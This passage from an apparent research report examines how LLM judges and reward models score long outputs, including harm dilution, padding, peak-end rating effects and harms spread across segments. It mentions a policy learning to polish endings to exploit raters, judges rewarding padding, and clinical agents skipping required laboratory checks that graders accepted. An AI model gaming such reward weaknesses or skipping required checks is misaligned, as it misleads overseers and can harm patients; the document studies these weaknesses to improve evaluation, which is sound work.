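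The prompt also affects scores. When Aksoy and colleagues removed its descriptions of what each score range meant, Gemma 4's average score for negated passages rose from 81 to 91.

These judges rated similarity, and two passages that differ in one sentence out of 19 are similar. A judge of quality might penalize a negated dosage instruction much more heavily. The experiment shows that unwritten rules differ between judges, but it doesn't show how strongly a judge of quality would dilute a harm.

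### Finding errors in long responses

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges of quality notice errors in long text. They took 100 prompts and had Gemini 2.5 write responses of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two copies of a response, inserting a false or harmful passage into one and a similar but true or harmless passage at the same place in the other. A judge succeeded if it preferred the copy without the false or harmful passage. The test had 7,200 pairs.

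Huang, He and colleagues ran it on two models from 2024. GPT-4o's accuracy generally fell as responses got longer, and it was lowest for errors in the middle of a response. A Skywork classifier, which outputs a score directly instead of writing a verdict, had accuracy that varied less with length, but it was better at catching errors near the end. They suggest that this is because its training pairs begin with the same prompt and differ only later.

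The number of insertions grew with length, at one per 1,000 tokens. If a single response contained all of them, the test would not show how judges handle one rare harm. Suppose every 1,000 tokens hold ten segments, and each insertion lowers one segment's score from 0.9 to 0.1. The mean then falls by 0.08 at every length, whereas a single insertion in 8,000 tokens would lower it by only 0.01. A judge that averaged would look steady in the test and still miss a lone harm. Repeated insertions are also easier to catch, because a judge that notices each one 30% of the time would notice at least one of eight in 94% of the longest responses.

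However, the number of pairs, 7,200, suggests a different design. Putting all the insertions in one response would give 1,600 pairs (100 prompts × eight lengths × two kinds of error). If each insertion instead made its own pair, there would be 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 pairs per prompt for each kind of error, or exactly 7,200 in total. Each pair would then contain a single error, and the classifier's steadiness would be real evidence against strong dilution. The paper describes keeping the density of insertions constant, but this does not establish which design it used.

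Overall scores can fail to separate similar responses. In the same benchmark's main test, GPT-4.1 identified the best response 74.6% of the time when it judged the candidates together, but only 53.1% when it scored each one separately. Huang, He and colleagues explain that language models often give similar responses identical scores, and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. In GRPO, a group of identical scores provides no learning signal for the policy.

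### Newer judges

More recent tests also find that judges miss many single errors when they read everything at once. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on the work of AI agents that search for information and write reports. The researchers edited one reasoning step or one passage of a report to introduce a known failure, then checked whether a judge scored the original higher. The judge scored either the full text or only the edited piece and its original counterpart. The table shows how often the original scored higher.

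| Judge and material | Full text, rubric | Piece, rubric | Full text, no rubric | Piece, no rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 37.1% | 55.7% | 22.9% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4, reports | 38.0% | 55.3% | 32.0% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 24.1% | 55.4% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports | 32.5% | 56.9% | 12.5% | 23.2% |

Ties again count as failures, so a judge can do worse than a coin flip. Scoring the piece helped in every row, usually by a wide margin.

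The comparison gives local judging an advantage, though, because the researchers already knew which piece contained the failure. A developer would have to score every piece and combine the results, which would bring back false alarms and dilution. In a separate test, the judges did worse when they had to pick the original from a set containing four to seven flawed versions.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human experts on outputs that averaged about 9,250 tokens. Across 32 combinations of model and instructions, average agreement was 56.4%, and the best combination reached 67.4%. Accuracy generally fell with length for research reports, surveys and long reasoning, but not for creative writing or medical reviews. These comparisons use different documents at each length, so they do not isolate the effect of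 length the way inserting an error does.

A judge asked for one overall score, with no written rule for combining local judgments, can still reward padding. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens on simulation in general, with only a few sentences about the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

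### One score for a whole checklist

A developer can give the judge a rubric and still ask for a single score. Gunjal and colleagues compared this with their weighted sum of separate verdicts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For whole-checklist scoring, the judge saw all the criteria and rated the response from 1 to 10. HealthBench-1k is a 1,000-question subset of HealthBench, and GPQA Diamond is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

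| Training reward | HealthBench-1k | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Separate verdicts, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Separate verdicts, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Whole checklist, rubrics by o3-mini | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Whole checklist, rubrics by GPT-4o | 31.9 | 36.6 |
| Overall score, with a reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |

Whole-checklist scoring did better in all four comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a judge can balance the criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights can. The science gains of 5 to 6 points are uncertain because each model's results had a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points over four evaluations. HealthBench mostly measures coverage, but in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, whole-checklist scoring also preserved appropriateness better than the plain sum did.

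The disadvantage is that the developer no longer controls the weights. In an experiment with whole-checklist scoring, a policy trained with the importance weights in the rubric scored 37.2 on HealthBench-1k, and one trained without them scored 37.6. Either the judge inferred similar priorities from the criteria, or the weights had little effect on its scores. A developer who marks a safety criterion as essential therefore cannot assume it will count for more.

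### How people form an overall judgment

Many reward models learn from people's overall ratings, so they can also learn any rule people unknowingly use to combine local judgments into those ratings. Psychologists have studied such rules mostly with unpleasant experiences, where they can compare a moment-by-moment record with a later overall rating.

The best-known experiment is *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. In the short trial, participants held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still painful but less so. When they had to choose a trial to repeat, a significant majority chose the long one.

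To see which rules fit this choice, suppose for illustration that discomfort is 8 out of 10 for the first 60 seconds and then falls steadily to 6.

| Rule for total discomfort | Short trial | Long trial | Which trial seems worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over seconds | 480 | 690 | Long |
| Mean | 8.0 | 7.7 | Short |
| Average of worst moment and last moment | 8.0 | 7.0 | Short |

The choice is inconsistent with the sum but fits both of the other rules. Like padding, the extra 30 seconds lower the average discomfort by adding something less bad. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) treat it as a principle of logic that adding moments of misery should make an experience worse overall. Both people's judgments and the mean can violate this principle.

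Other experiments separate the remaining rules. Fredrickson and Kahneman had people watch short, plotless film clips and report their feelings continuously with a slider. *From Experience to Memory* recounts that a weighted average of the most extreme moment and the final moments best predicted how people later rated a clip. This is called the peak-end effect, and the small influence of an experience's length is called duration neglect. Doctors could in principle exploit both by prolonging a painful procedure with a milder ending. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* examines the ethics of doing so.

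Later research supports the peak-end effect, but not as a complete rule. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effects of duration or the beginning. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, which used a demanding mental task, the average, the peak and the end each helped predict the effort people remembered, but the total did not.

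The effect also has limits, which *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews. It weakens when people give their ratings weeks later. When people in three national samples rated an ordinary day, the duration-weighted average of their feelings predicted the rating best, and the end of the day hardly mattered.

None of these experiments asked people to rate long texts, so applying them to reward models is an inference. If a rater averaged the worst passage and the last one, answer A in the running example would score 0.50 with its harmful segment in the middle and 0.10 with that segment at the end. B would score 0.80. Extra good segments in the middle would not dilute the harm, but a pleasant closing sentence after a harmful ending would raise A from 0.10 to 0.50. If the rater never noticed the harm, A would score 0.90 and beat B. A reward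 model trained on such ratings could give good endings too much weight, and a policy could then improve its endings without improving the rest.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a little direct evidence on how people judge AI-written text of different lengths. In the study, 24 people judged 15 AI answers to critical-thinking questions. Seven of the answers had a wrong conclusion, though the researchers had left the reasoning before it intact. The estimated chance of catching the error was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. The longest answer had only 150 words, and the margins of error overlap, so the effect of length is uncertain. But people missed the error about half the time or more at every length, even though it was always in the conclusion, so a rater won't necessarily notice a fault just because it comes at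 the end.

### Harms that exist only across segments

Some failures, such as a contradiction between two sentences, are not visible in any single segment. Suppose one sentence of a medical answer records that the patient is allergic to penicillin, and another recommends amoxicillin, which is a kind of penicillin. Each sentence is acceptable alone, so a judge that reads them separately might give each 0.9. It might also give 0.9 to each sentence of an answer that records no allergy and recommends amoxicillin. Any rule that combines only these scores, whether fixed or learned, must then give both answers the same total.

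The same happens when an answer recommends two medicines that both contain paracetamol, each at a safe dose, but the combined dose is dangerous.

A developer can try to keep judging segments locally but add context. A judge that reads the earlier text before scoring each segment can lower the score of the amoxicillin sentence. This works only if the judge connects that sentence to the allergy, and if the allergy comes second, the fault appears at the allergy sentence, which only reports a fact. The developer could instead check every pair of segments. An output of n segments needs n(n − 1)/2 checks, which is 190 for 20 segments and 19,900 for 200. If each check had an independent 1% false-alarm rate, 190 checks would wrongly flag 85% of clean outputs. Pair checks would also miss any harm that requires three segments together.

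A judge that reads the whole output has all the text it needs, and some evidence suggests that judges use it. Aksoy and colleagues compared altered sentences in their original context with the same sentences surrounded by text on an unrelated subject. Similarity scores were higher with the unrelated text in 19 of 21 combinations of model and alteration, by up to 9.7 points. The original context may have lowered scores because it contradicted the altered sentence. In *Time to REFLECT*, judges that read everything were better at noticing reports that drifted off topic and shallow reflection on what the agent had found. Judges that saw only the edited piece were better at noticing missing evidence and steps that made no progress.

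A judge that reads the whole output can still get it wrong, as the catalyst example shows. Local judging can also be unreliable, even with a written formula, because the local judgments can be noisy. Aksoy and colleagues also had Gemma 4 break each passage into short factual statements and used a fixed formula to measure how many statements two passages shared. Identical passages averaged only 58 out of 100, because the model extracted different statements each time. Their score fell from 71 for passages of up to three sentences to 53 for those of 14 or more.

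Since the methods miss different things, a developer can use them together. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a necessary laboratory check. A rule-based checker caught 71%, and a majority vote of language-model judges caught 87%. Together, the checker and the judges caught 97%, about what we would expect if their misses were independent.

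The agent also skipped checks in runs that nobody had altered. Among 587 such runs that the grader had accepted, the checker flagged nine in which the agent correctly ordered nothing but had never looked up the result that would justify that decision. However, if a developer rejects a run whenever either method flags it, a false alarm from either one is enough to reject a sound run.
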